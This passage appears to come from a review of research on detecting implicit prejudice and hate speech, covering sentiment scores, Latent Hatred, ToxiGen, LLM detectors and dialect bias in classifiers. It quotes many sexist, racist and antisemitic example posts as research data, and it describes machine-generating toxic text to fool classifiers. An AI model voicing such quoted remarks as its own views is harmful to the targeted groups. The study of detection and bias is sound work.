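For the sixth question, annotators write two to four short statements in a simple form such as "women are less qualified". One post in the collection jokes about being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names. Its published frame marks the post as offensive but not intended to offend, lists Korean people as the group, and gives the implied statement that they "have weird names". Because the frame records offence and intention separately, annotators can label such a post offensive without accusing its writer of malice.

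Writing out the implied statement also connects posts that share few words. Wiegand and colleagues point out that "Men should drive and women should cook" and "Get back in the kitchen" both imply that women belong in the kitchen. The second does not mention women, and the two could differ in sentiment, but their implied statement would be the same.

The resulting collection contains 44,671 posts, each annotated by three people, and about 34,000 different pairs of a group and an implied statement. Pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive and 74% on whether it concerned a group, which is fair agreement for such a subjective task. The annotators all lived in the US or Canada and 82% were white, so they may have missed implications that are obvious to people elsewhere or to the groups concerned.

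Framing can influence annotators too. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) collected tweets containing that phrase and found in a pilot study that annotators were more likely to judge a statement sexist when the phrase came before it. A disclaimer may lead annotators to infer a prejudice that the rest of the tweet does not imply.

For flattering prejudice, the order of the questions is a bigger problem. Annotators saw the question about groups only if they had said the post might be offensive. If all three annotators took "Women are like flowers who need to be cherished!" as a compliment, the collection would contain no implied statement for it. Social Bias Frames can represent flattering prejudice, but the collection probably contains too little of it.

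### Why tone does not determine prejudice

The argument against using sentiment scores to identify prejudice has three premises:

1. A sentiment score estimates the tone of the evaluation that a text expresses.
2. Prejudice in a text is a demeaning claim or assumption about a group.
3. A text with a positive or negative tone may or may not contain such a claim or assumption.

A sentiment score alone therefore cannot show whether a post is prejudiced, even if the score is correct. The table gives an invented example of each combination, with its VADER score.

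| | Implies a demeaning view of a group | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | "Women make good secretaries, it's in their nature." (+0.44) | "Amina is a good secretary." (+0.44) |
| Negative tone | "This street has been horrible since the Somalis came." (−0.54) | "It's horrible that landlords here turn Somalis away." (−0.54) |

Both posts in each row have the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. The scores are also reasonable as measures of tone. The last post is an angry objection to racism, so a classifier can correctly label it negative, but a researcher would be wrong to count that label as hostility to Somalis.

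Scoring sentiment toward the group instead of the whole post can reveal prejudice when the demeaning view is a negative evaluation of that group. This would help with the last post, whose anger is directed at landlords. It might also work for the example of the immigrant's English, if the classifier could infer the low opinion of other immigrants. But it would not work for "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess", a statement that researchers use to illustrate benevolent sexism. The statement praises women, and the harm lies in the restricted role that such praise helps to justify. A developer could train a classifier to label it negative, but the label would then reflect a theory of sexism rather than the statement's tone.

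*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) uses separate yes-or-no questions for hostile and benevolent sexism, so a speech can be marked as containing either, both or neither. A single scale from negative to positive could not show that a speech contains both, and might average them to neutral.

The second premise is also open to dispute. The classic definition of prejudice is a negative attitude toward a group, and anyone who accepts that definition may deny that sincere admiration can be prejudiced. The post about secretaries would then express a stereotype but not prejudice. The bottom row of the table would still not change, because people who hate racism and people who hate immigrants can both write angry posts.

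Angry or sad posts about racism are common enough to need separate study. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares the language of racial microaggressions with that of posts in which Black users recall experiencing them. Someone who recalls such a remark may well quote it, so the two kinds of post can contain the same words. The annotators for *Latent Hatred* were explicitly reminded that pointing out racism is not hate speech.

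The argument shows that all four combinations are possible, but not how common each one is. If nearly all prejudiced posts were negative and nearly all other posts were not, a sentiment score would still be a good clue to prejudice.

### How tone and prejudice are related in collected posts

Jha and Mamidi measured how sentiment relates to sexism. They collected tweets they judged benevolently sexist and took hostile and non-sexist tweets from an existing dataset. They then used a lexicon-based program to score the sentiment of all the tweets.

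| Type of tweet | Unique tweets | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sexism | 2,254 | 3% | 10% | 86% |
| Benevolent sexism | 712 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Neither | 7,129 | 7% | 77% | 16% |

At these rates, a rule that labelled every negative tweet in this collection as sexist would find about 1,970 of the 2,966 sexist tweets, a recall of 66%. It would also flag about 1,120 tweets that were not sexist, so its precision would be 64%. The rule would find 86% of the tweets expressing hostile sexism but only 3% of those expressing benevolent sexism. Positive tone would be a better sign of benevolent sexism in this collection than negative tone.

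The 83% figure is probably too high for benevolent sexism in general. Jha and Mamidi found their tweets by searching for phrases such as "as good as a man", "smart for a girl" and "love of a woman". "Good", "smart" and "love" are positive words, so the search favoured tweets that a word-list program would score as positive. The tweets in the "neither" group also came from a search for potentially racist or sexist material, which makes them a poor sample of ordinary conversation. The study gives clear evidence that sexist tweets can score as positive, but not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

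The evidence on microaggressions is less direct. Breitfeller and colleagues show that a sentiment tool can label one as positive, but they do not report how often this happens. They also give scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" scored 0.07 and "For a female, you've got backbone" scored 0.12. None of the seven examples they print with scores scored above 0.27. Toxicity differs from negative sentiment, but these low scores show that a tool built to find offensive language can also miss remarks that their targets found hurtful.

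The tone of the microaggressions in a dataset also depends on how researchers find them. Of 59 self-reported sexist remarks, about half attributed a stereotype to someone. Such remarks were rare among the 19 microaggressions that Breitfeller and colleagues found on Reddit, most of which treated women as objects or second-class citizens. Two of the published Reddit examples contain the phrases "gross bimbo" and "stupid girl", which a sentiment classifier would readily label negative. Nineteen posts are too few to estimate how common each kind is, but a study based on reported remarks could easily overstate the share of prejudice that sounds friendly.

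By contrast, in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) read 200 randomly chosen implicitly abusive posts from the Social Bias Frames collection and found none with positive or neutral sentiment. Given the sample size, such posts are unlikely to make up more than about 2% of the implicitly abusive posts in that collection.

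This is compatible with Jha and Mamidi's result, because the posts are very different. The Social Bias Frames collection draws heavily on offensive joke forums and white-supremacist sites, and its annotators considered implications about groups only after deciding that a post might be offensive. Wiegand and colleagues also judged the sentiment themselves. A person who understands a cruel joke will call it negative, whereas a program may find no negative word in it. Their result shows that posts people recognise as abusive nearly always express a negative attitude, but not that a sentiment classifier would detect it.

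### When negative sentiment is a usable proxy

One could still argue that negative sentiment toward a named group is good enough for practical purposes. Open hostility is easier to find than flattering prejudice, and it may be what a moderator or researcher cares about most. Jha and Mamidi's program labelled 86% of hostile tweets negative, which supports this view.

People write negative sentences about a group for many reasons. Wiegand and colleagues collected 2,221 English sentences in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women were the subject of a negative verb. Five crowd workers judged each sentence, and 56% of the sentences were considered abusive by majority vote. The other 44% included "Jews grieve for Orlando" and "Women dread return of Taliban overseas". In the German set of 970 sentences, 52% were abusive. Counting all these sentences as prejudice would thus have been wrong almost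 half the time.

These sentences were also simpler than ordinary posts, because Wiegand and colleagues left out negations and reports of other people's views. Either can make a negative statement about a group harmless. Such reports can outnumber sincere statements. When Wiegand and colleagues sampled 50 tweets containing the clause "homosexuality is unnatural" for their 2021 paper, 76% reported the claim and clearly opposed it.

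Searching for a group's name followed by a negative verb would also miss a lot of abuse. In two samples of 200 abusive sentences from older datasets, the group performed the action in 80% and 84% of sentences. Verbs made up 70% of the predicates in both samples, and 79% and 92% of those verbs were negative. If these shares can be multiplied, the search would find about 44% of the abusive sentences in one dataset (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.79) and 54% in the other. Including negative nouns and adjectives would find more abuse, but probably also more harmless sentences.

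Negative sentiment works best as a proxy for prejudice when the prejudice of interest is openly hostile, the negative feeling is directed at the group itself, and few writers are quoting or condemning prejudice. A forum whose members routinely attack one group may come close to meeting these conditions. A general search for posts about immigrants after a racist attack would not, because many of the angriest posts would probably be about the attacker. Negative sentiment can still help in that case by giving human readers a shorter list of posts to check. They would also need to read some of the positive and neutral posts, since a post like "For an immigrant, she writes good English" would not be on the list.

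## Detectors trained to find implicit prejudice: what they miss

A detector can learn to flag posts like "For an immigrant, she writes good English" only if its training labels mark such posts as prejudiced. Most researchers who build these detectors label implicit hate speech instead. Their best detectors find roughly 70 to 80% of it in the dataset they were trained on and usually do worse on other datasets.

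### Labels, training and output

A hate speech detector and a sentiment classifier can both be fine-tuned copies of BERT, but they learn different things from the same post because their training labels differ. The post "It's horrible that landlords here turn Somalis away" is a negative example for the sentiment classifier and a harmless one for the hate speech detector.

Information about tone adds little once a detector is trained on hate labels. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) gave a tweet classifier the estimated probabilities of fear, anger, joy and other emotions in each tweet. The classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.771 to 0.773, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

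Most detectors output a probability that a post is hateful, and some also write out the implied view. *Latent Hatred* trained GPT-2, an early language model, to do this. One tweet warned that white people would soon no longer be a majority anywhere. GPT-2 produced "whites have been driven out of the country", while the annotators had written "minorities want to take over the world". A moderator who read only GPT-2's version would miss the accusation against minorities.

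### Latent Hatred

*Latent Hatred* takes its tweets from American hate groups. It covers eight ideologies from a 2019 report by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and uses the three most-followed Twitter accounts for each. These accounts posted 4.7 million tweets between 2015 and 2017. The paper keeps tweets that contain words typical of each ideology, then removes openly offensive ones using an existing classifier and lists of slurs.

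Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet. At least two agreed on 95.3% of tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. By majority vote, 13,291 tweets were labelled not hateful, 4,909 implicit hate and 933 explicit hate.

Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes, a task on which crowd workers had agreed less than 30% of the time. They rejected 756 tweets, about 15%, as not hateful. Three classes were rare, so the researchers used BERT to search for more examples and added posts from two other datasets. This brought the total to 6,346, including 80 posts that fitted none of the six classes. The last column of the table shows how often the researchers' best detector labelled posts in each class as harmless.

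| Class | Example | Before expansion | After expansion | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement | Praise for Hitler or for white unity | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Holocaust denial | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
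| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

The three classes with the lowest miss rates, including irony, are the ones the researchers expanded. They had used BERT to find many of the added examples, so another version of BERT would probably detect those examples easily too. Irony may therefore be harder to detect than its low miss rate implies. The expansion also raised irony's share from 3% to 13%, so the final dataset does not show how common irony is among hate groups.

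Some of the collection's classes are openly hostile, and because it was drawn from hate groups, it probably contains few backhanded compliments. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that a detector would flag the remark about the immigrant's English.

The table below shows the first results for separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. HateSonar and Perspective are existing tools, used here without retraining. The last version of BERT had extra training examples, made by translating tweets into Russian and back.

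| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Perspective | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| BERT | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| BERT with translated examples | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The published figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 0.53. Perspective scored only slightly higher than that, and HateSonar scored lower. Training on suitable labels helped far more than switching from word counts to BERT. When BERT was also used to predict the class, its macro-F1 was at most 0.59.

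### ToxiGen

Implicit hate is hard to collect because nobody can search for it by keyword. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write it. They collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences about each of 13 minority groups, and a similar set of subtly toxic ones. They gave GPT-3 a few sentences from one set at a time, and it wrote more like them. This produced 274,186 statements, half meant to be toxic and half meant to be harmless, and 98.2% of them contain no swear words or slurs. For about 14,000 of the statements, the researchers used an existing toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards examples that such classifiers misjudge.

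The main advantage of machine-written examples is that each group appears in about as many toxic statements as harmless ones, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging every mention of Muslims or women. The examples are also realistic enough that annotators thought humans had written 90.5% of a sample.

The labels are less reliable. Hartvigsen and colleagues labeled each statement by the type of prompt that produced it, so any statement generated from toxic examples counted as toxic. In a check of 125 prompts, annotators agreed with the intended label for 95.2% of the harmless statements generated without the classifier's guidance, but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. For toxic statements generated with that guidance, agreement fell to 40.3%.

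Training on this data still helped. The next table shows the AUC for HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen toxic post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Test data | HateBERT | HateBERT trained on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 |
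| *Latent Hatred* | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The gains on the three collections of human writing are useful, but much smaller than the gain on ToxiGen. A good deal of what HateBERT learned from GPT-3's toxic sentences evidently did not carry over to sentences written by people.

### Slurs and group names as shortcuts

*Latent Hatred* reports that 70% and 74% of the hateful posts in two large older collections of tweets contain a swear word, compared with 3.2% of the hateful tweets in its own collection. A detector trained on either older collection can find most of the hateful posts there by looking for swear words, so it learns little about recognizing hateful posts without them.

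Detectors can also use group names as a shortcut. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in the Social Bias Frames collection occur in toxic posts. A detector that flagged every such mention would usually be right, so training would do little to teach it what each post implies. It would then miss prejudice in posts that name no group, such as "Get back in the kitchen".

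The scores of large recent models also depend on which group is named. Cheremetiev and colleagues tested their best detector on the same insult about different groups. The probability of hate was 0.69 for "Jews are stupid", 0.65 for Black people, 0.53 for white people and 0.41 for "They are stupid". A lower score for "they" is reasonable, because the word may not refer to a social group. But the gap between the scores for Jews and white people must come from the group name, since the rest of the sentence is the same.

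### Missing knowledge and disputed labels

*Latent Hatred* examines 100 hateful tweets that its best detector missed. About a quarter depended on how the tweet presented a person or group, and 19% on an unstated link between two statements. For example, "I like him and he's white" implies that being white is a reason to like him. Other misses involved colloquial phrases (17%), coded symbols (15%), irony (15%), common sense (11%) or metaphor (7%).

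Knowledge of the community under attack can help a detector find implicit hate. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection...* (2026) describes a multi-agent framework in which several LLM prompts work together and draw on such knowledge. It found 75% of hateful posts, compared with 42 to 59% for ordinary prompts, and its balanced accuracy of 0.86 implies that it also correctly labelled about 97% of harmless posts. Its errors included stereotypes that a reader could recognise only with broader social and political knowledge.

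Some apparent misses are labelling errors. Brook and Markov point to a tweet that begins "Berlin is the new Jerusalem" and reports that more Israeli Jews are moving to Germany. It is labelled hateful but reads like a link to a news story. Conversely, Cheremetiev and colleagues' detector flagged a tweet that complains of a "white-guilt concept that's ravaging western-societies", which counts as a false alarm because the tweet is labelled harmless. A detector that agreed with careful readers on every tweet would therefore not get a perfect score.

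### From one dataset to another

A fair measure of transfer compares two detectors on the same test posts, one trained on the dataset those posts come from and one trained on a different dataset. The table makes this comparison using macro-F1 scores from Cheremetiev and colleagues. NV-Embed is a seven-billion-parameter model that turns text into lists of numbers called embeddings. LAHN is an earlier detector based on RoBERTa.

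| Test data | NV-Embed, trained on the same dataset | NV-Embed, trained on *Latent Hatred* | LAHN, trained on *Latent Hatred* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred* | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.870 | 0.770 | 0.640 |
| DynaHate | 0.904 | 0.726 | 0.495 |
| ToxiGen | 0.867 | 0.848 | 0.645 |

The two detectors perform almost equally on the dataset they were trained on. LAHN does much worse than the other detector on the other datasets, and no better than guessing on DynaHate. Its DynaHate score is low partly because people wrote many of those posts specifically to fool a RoBERTa detector.

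Some of the drop occurs because the datasets label different things. *Social Bias Frames* marks posts that annotators found offensive, whereas *Latent Hatred* marks attacks on protected groups. A rude joke about nobody in particular could be marked in the first but not in the second, so no detector could match both sets of labels.

Before 2025, the usual remedy was contrastive training, which changes how similar a model's representations of two texts are. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) describes a version that pulls each post toward a written statement of what it implies. "Get back in the kitchen" would move closer to "women belong in the kitchen", and so to other posts that imply the same thing. After training on *Latent Hatred*, this method scored 0.607 on Social Bias Frames. A later method grouped similar posts with the same label, without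 needing implied statements, and scored 0.652.

Cheremetiev and colleagues took a simpler approach. They put a short instruction to classify the text as hate or no hate before each tweet, converted the instruction and tweet into a single embedding, and passed it to a small classifier. They fine-tuned the embedding model and the classifier together. On ToxiGen, this beat LAHN by 20 points. Size explains some but not all of the gain, because Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model of similar size fine-tuned in much the same way, scored only 0.714. Embedding models may transfer better because they have already been trained extensively to place texts with similar meanings close together.

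### Background, coding types and routing

Other recent methods try to supply what a post leaves out. The table compares their gains on *Latent Hatred* with the gain from specialised embeddings. The studies used different measures and test samples, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Measure | Baseline | Score with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background written by an LLM (Brook and Markov) | Macro-F1 | 0.72 (same classifier, post only) | 0.75 |
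| Types of coding (Wei and colleagues) | F1 for hate | 0.63 (same model without the types) | 0.70 |
| Specialised embeddings (Cheremetiev and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 0.81 (LAHN) | 0.82 |
| Routing by difficulty (Wang and colleagues) | F1 for hate | 0.66 (GPT-4 alone) | 0.71 |

Brook and Markov first asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google LLM, for factual background on each tweet, without mentioning hate speech. A second program converted the tweet and the background into separate embeddings, and a small neural network classified the pair. This worked better than having the LLM rewrite the tweet to include the background, which lowered the score to 0.71.

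The improvement over older sources of knowledge was small, since ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, had already reached 0.74. Looking up names in Wikipedia lowered the score to 0.70. This method supplied a description of trump cards for a tweet about Donald Trump's visa applications.

Background information that an LLM adds to a tweet can also mislead a detector. In about 4,300 test tweets, it caused 158 new misses and 187 new false alarms. One false alarm was a tweet warning about what joining the "groypers", a far-right movement, does to people's lives. The added text correctly described groypers as holding white supremacist views, and the detector then flagged the warning. Many of the new misses were short, openly violent tweets whose hostile words made up only a small part of the combined text.

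The conversation around a post also provides context, but evidence that it helps detectors is mixed. Brook and Markov cite three studies in which comments, article titles or similar context raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which it made no difference or worsened performance. In one study, annotators labelled 18% of posts abusive when they saw the posts alone and 10% when they also saw the conversation. Detectors trained on the labels made with the conversation visible did worse when they were given the conversation too. *Latent Hatred* contains only isolated tweets, so nobody can use it to test whether the conversation would help.

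Wei and colleagues gave LLMs information about their six types of coding. In their more successful method, the model processes the post together with the name, definition or an example of each type, and a simple classifier then classifies the post from the model's internal numbers. The best version of Llama 2 scored 0.70, up from 0.63 without the types. That gain is probably inflated, because it is the best of 21 combinations, several of which scored below the baseline. BERT had also reached 0.70 on this dataset in 2021, although on a different split of the tweets.

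Wang and colleagues sort posts before classifying them. A small model assigns each post to one of three routes:

- If the meaning is clear from the wording, a small classifier decides at once.
- If the post alludes to a particular person, group or event, an LLM writes an explanation, and a small model classifies the post and explanation together.
- If the meaning depends on missing context, an LLM infers a likely situation with the help of written rules. Other LLM prompts have revised these rules after checking the results on training examples.

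This saves a lot of computing. The system makes about 0.7 LLM calls per post, compared with 2.5 for DuPL, a competing system that prompts an LLM to generate arguments about possible signs of hate. On Social Bias Frames, the system takes 1.8 seconds per post and DuPL takes 6.4. On *Latent Hatred*, the system was more accurate than DuPL (69.6% against 66.9%), but DuPL had the higher F1 (0.74 against 0.71).

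Better sorting would not help much. The small model chose the right route for 85% of these tweets, and when Wang and colleagues used human decisions instead, the system's accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 70.1%. The harder problem is judging a post once it is on the right route. The system needs very few labelled examples, which helps with a new language or topic. Where thousands of labels are available, ordinary fine-tuning may work better. BERT reached 78% accuracy on this dataset in 2021, though the test samples may have had different shares of hateful tweets.

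### Irony and negation in hateful posts

Positive words can cause errors in hate detectors, as they do in sentiment classifiers. Wang and colleagues' system labelled "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" harmless, although the remark mocks the persecution of a minority. They attribute the error to "enjoy" and "facilities", which led the LLM to infer an innocent context. The system also missed a Chinese comment that a woman who had been promoted quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses". The commenter never says how she got promoted, and the literal wording praises a professional skill.

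Among the 100 missed tweets from *Latent Hatred*, 15 involved irony. Yet if the miss rates and sizes of the six classes are representative, the irony class should make up only about 5% of all misses. The difference is probably because many ironic tweets carry another label. Each tweet has only one class, so an ironic stereotype may count as a stereotype. Scores for the irony class therefore understate how often irony causes detectors to miss tweets.

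Background information does little to help detectors recognize irony. When Brook and Markov's classifier sorted hateful tweets into classes, its F1 for irony was 0.56 without background information and 0.58 with it. An encyclopedic note can explain who Disney employs, but it can't show whether the writer of a tweet is sincerely horrified.

The error analysis in *Latent Hatred* has no category for negation, but one of the difficult examples is "POC need us and not the other way around", where "POC" means people of colour. Besides finding the scope of "not", a detector has to work out that "the other way around" stands for "we need them" and that the resulting one-sided dependence implies inferiority.

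Negation can occur in both demeaning and supportive statements about a group. Annotators for Hartvigsen and colleagues rated a sentence saying "we do not need to mention trans people" in an article on LGBTQ+ issues at least 4 out of 5 for harm. They gave the lowest score, 1, to a sentence saying that mentally disabled people should "not be forced into institutions". Both sentences contain "not" and the name of a group, so a detector can't use either feature to tell them apart.

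### Large language models asked directly

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three LLMs on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts from *Latent Hatred*, Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen, excluding posts with swear words. Each prompt contained six labelled examples. The table shows some of the results for the *Latent Hatred* tweets. The share of harmless tweets flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

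| Model | Form of the question | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | 63% | 20% |
| LLaMA 2 | Yes or no | 80% | 46% |
| LLaMA 2 | Fill in "hateful" or "neutral" | 93% | 63% |
| Mixtral | Choose A (yes) or B (no) | 99.5% | 93% |

Mixtral flagged nearly everything elsewhere, but on ToxiGen, with the same form of question, it found only 16% of the hateful statements and raised no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms elsewhere to the combination of sensitive groups and topics, as in the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". Most of the harmless statements in ToxiGen lack that combination.

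Even GPT-3.5's more moderate error rates would be a problem in ordinary use. If 20 of 1,000 posts were implicitly hateful, GPT-3.5 would correctly flag about 13 and wrongly flag about 193 others, so only 6% of the flagged posts would be hateful.

A moderator could cope with more errors if they could use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed, and by reading the probability that the model assigned to its answer. None of these methods worked well. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets, the best one gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 64 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

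Each method also produced similar confidence levels on easy and hard datasets. When asked for its confidence, LLaMA 2 mostly gave percentages between 70 and 80%. These happened to be near its accuracy on the harder posts, so it looked well calibrated there, but its confidence was too low on ToxiGen. The examples in the prompt may have contributed to this narrow range, because they came with confidence levels of 60 to 90%.

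These models are now old, but later ones also had trouble with the same tweets. When Brook and Markov prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash directly, its macro-F1 was 0.70, slightly below the 0.72 of their small classifier without background. It scored only 0.26 when naming the class, and 0.24 for irony. The prompt listed class names such as "incitement" and "inferiority" without defining them. On misogynous memes, Gemini scored 0.86 and the small classifier 0.79, so the weak results on the tweets may be due as much to the dataset's labels as to the model.

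*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-4o often misinterprets hateful metaphors. Newer models are not always more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 in their routing system, accuracy on *Latent Hatred* fell from 69.6% to 61.5%.

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and their broader knowledge should help with allusions and coded terms. Measuring that improvement will require better tests. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) evaluates GPT-5.1 on representative samples of posts in several languages. Because these samples contain hate at its natural rate, they can show how many harmless posts a moderator would have to read for each hateful one.

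## False alarms: dialect, identity words and posts that oppose prejudice

A detector that flags more posts usually finds more prejudice, but it also flags more harmless posts. Many of these false alarms are posts by members of the groups the detector is supposed to protect. People often name their own group when they write about their lives, which can set off a detector that treats group names as a sign of prejudice. People who face abuse also often quote it or argue against it.

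### Differences in scores and differences in errors

Classifier bias is a systematic difference in a classifier's scores or errors between social groups or dialects. To measure a difference in scores, a researcher changes only the group a sentence refers to and compares the scores. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct score, because it should be the same for both versions.

To measure a difference in errors, the researcher needs posts with correct labels. The usual measure of false alarms is the false-positive rate:

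false-positive rate = harmless posts flagged / all harmless posts

A classifier's scores can change with the name in a sentence without causing more false alarms for one group. Suppose a detector flags every post that scores above 0.50. If a harmless sentence scores 0.30 with one name and 0.33 with another, the detector flags neither version, so the difference causes no error. If the scores are 0.49 and 0.52, the same difference causes a false alarm. A detector could also give identical scores to both versions of every test sentence, yet raise more false alarms on posts in a dialect that the test sentences don't use.

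A difference in average scores between two groups' own posts is weaker evidence of bias. People in a flooded town will write more negative posts than people elsewhere, and an unbiased classifier should show this.

### Names and gender words in 219 sentiment systems

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) measured how scores changed with the race or gender of the person mentioned in a sentence. They wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking". They then made 8,640 sentences by filling in first names common among African Americans or European Americans, and pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". Fifty teams in a 2018 competition ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what they were for. The teams submitted 219 sets of scores from 0 to 1, each for either one emotion or overall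 sentiment.

Scores differed consistently by gender in 76% of the submissions and by race in 85%. The table shows how many submissions had each result for race.

| What the system rated | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
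| Positive sentiment | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems rated the same sentence as angrier and less positive when it contained an African American name rather than a European American one, but the differences were small. In the 29 systems that gave European American names more positive scores, sentences that scored lower with an African American name did so by an average of 0.011. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a shift of that size would move about 1% of posts across any cut-off. For gender, systems with a consistent bias showed an average difference of at most 0.03, though the largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34.

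A simple word-count system trained only on the competition's tweets showed tiny racial differences, mostly in the opposite direction. The pattern in the table therefore probably came from the teams' other resources, such as word lists and word representations learned from large amounts of text.

### African American English

The templates mention people from different groups but do not test how classifiers treat posts by those people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. In one of their examples, Google's Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95%.

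Twitter accounts do not usually list the user's race, so the researchers inferred dialect from the words of each tweet. They used an existing program, trained on 60 million tweets, their locations and US census data on race, to estimate the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English.

Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on two widely used datasets and compared their errors on the two dialects.

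| Training data | False alarm | Rate, AAE | Rate, white-aligned | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, even though its false-positive rate on them was five times as high. This can happen if annotators labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, because a classifier that flags nearly all of them will then usually be right. Comparing only accuracy would have suggested a bias in favour of AAE.

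The true rate of false alarms may be higher than 46.3%. If annotators wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, its error is counted as a correct prediction.

To see how much annotators contribute to the problem, the researchers asked crowd workers to label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the writer's likely race. The share of answers saying that an AAE tweet could offend someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that information about dialect changes labels, but not which labels are right.

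Critics object to using programs to infer dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls the practice "tricky and contended" and warns that detecting dialect can become a proxy for detecting race. The inference is also imprecise. In Sap and colleagues' data, the program's estimates correlated at only 0.21 with users' self-reported race. Some words that the program associates with AAE are profanities, so part of the difference in false alarms may reflect swearing. The same program supplied the dialect labels for *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), so its mistakes could affect more than one study.

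Sap and colleagues also ran a classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, so this comparison does not depend on the program. The classifier classed 20.0% of tweets by African Americans as offensive, compared with 13.5% of tweets by white users. The tweets had no correct labels, so the difference indicates bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally inoffensive, as the researchers assumed. The problem also extends beyond two datasets. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets, and the classifiers tended to flag AAE tweets at substantially higher rates.

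### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the CheckList method to hate speech. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short examples. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and the other 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants".

Several of these tests cover counter-speech, which challenges or condemns hate, and reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The table shows the error rates of four detectors, in percent. The two versions of BERT were trained on the two datasets Sap and colleagues used.

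| Test | Example | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Hate condemned without a quotation | "You have to stop calling women disgusting." | 70.9 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 20.6 |
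| Reclaimed slurs | "We fought hard for queer rights." | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants." | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
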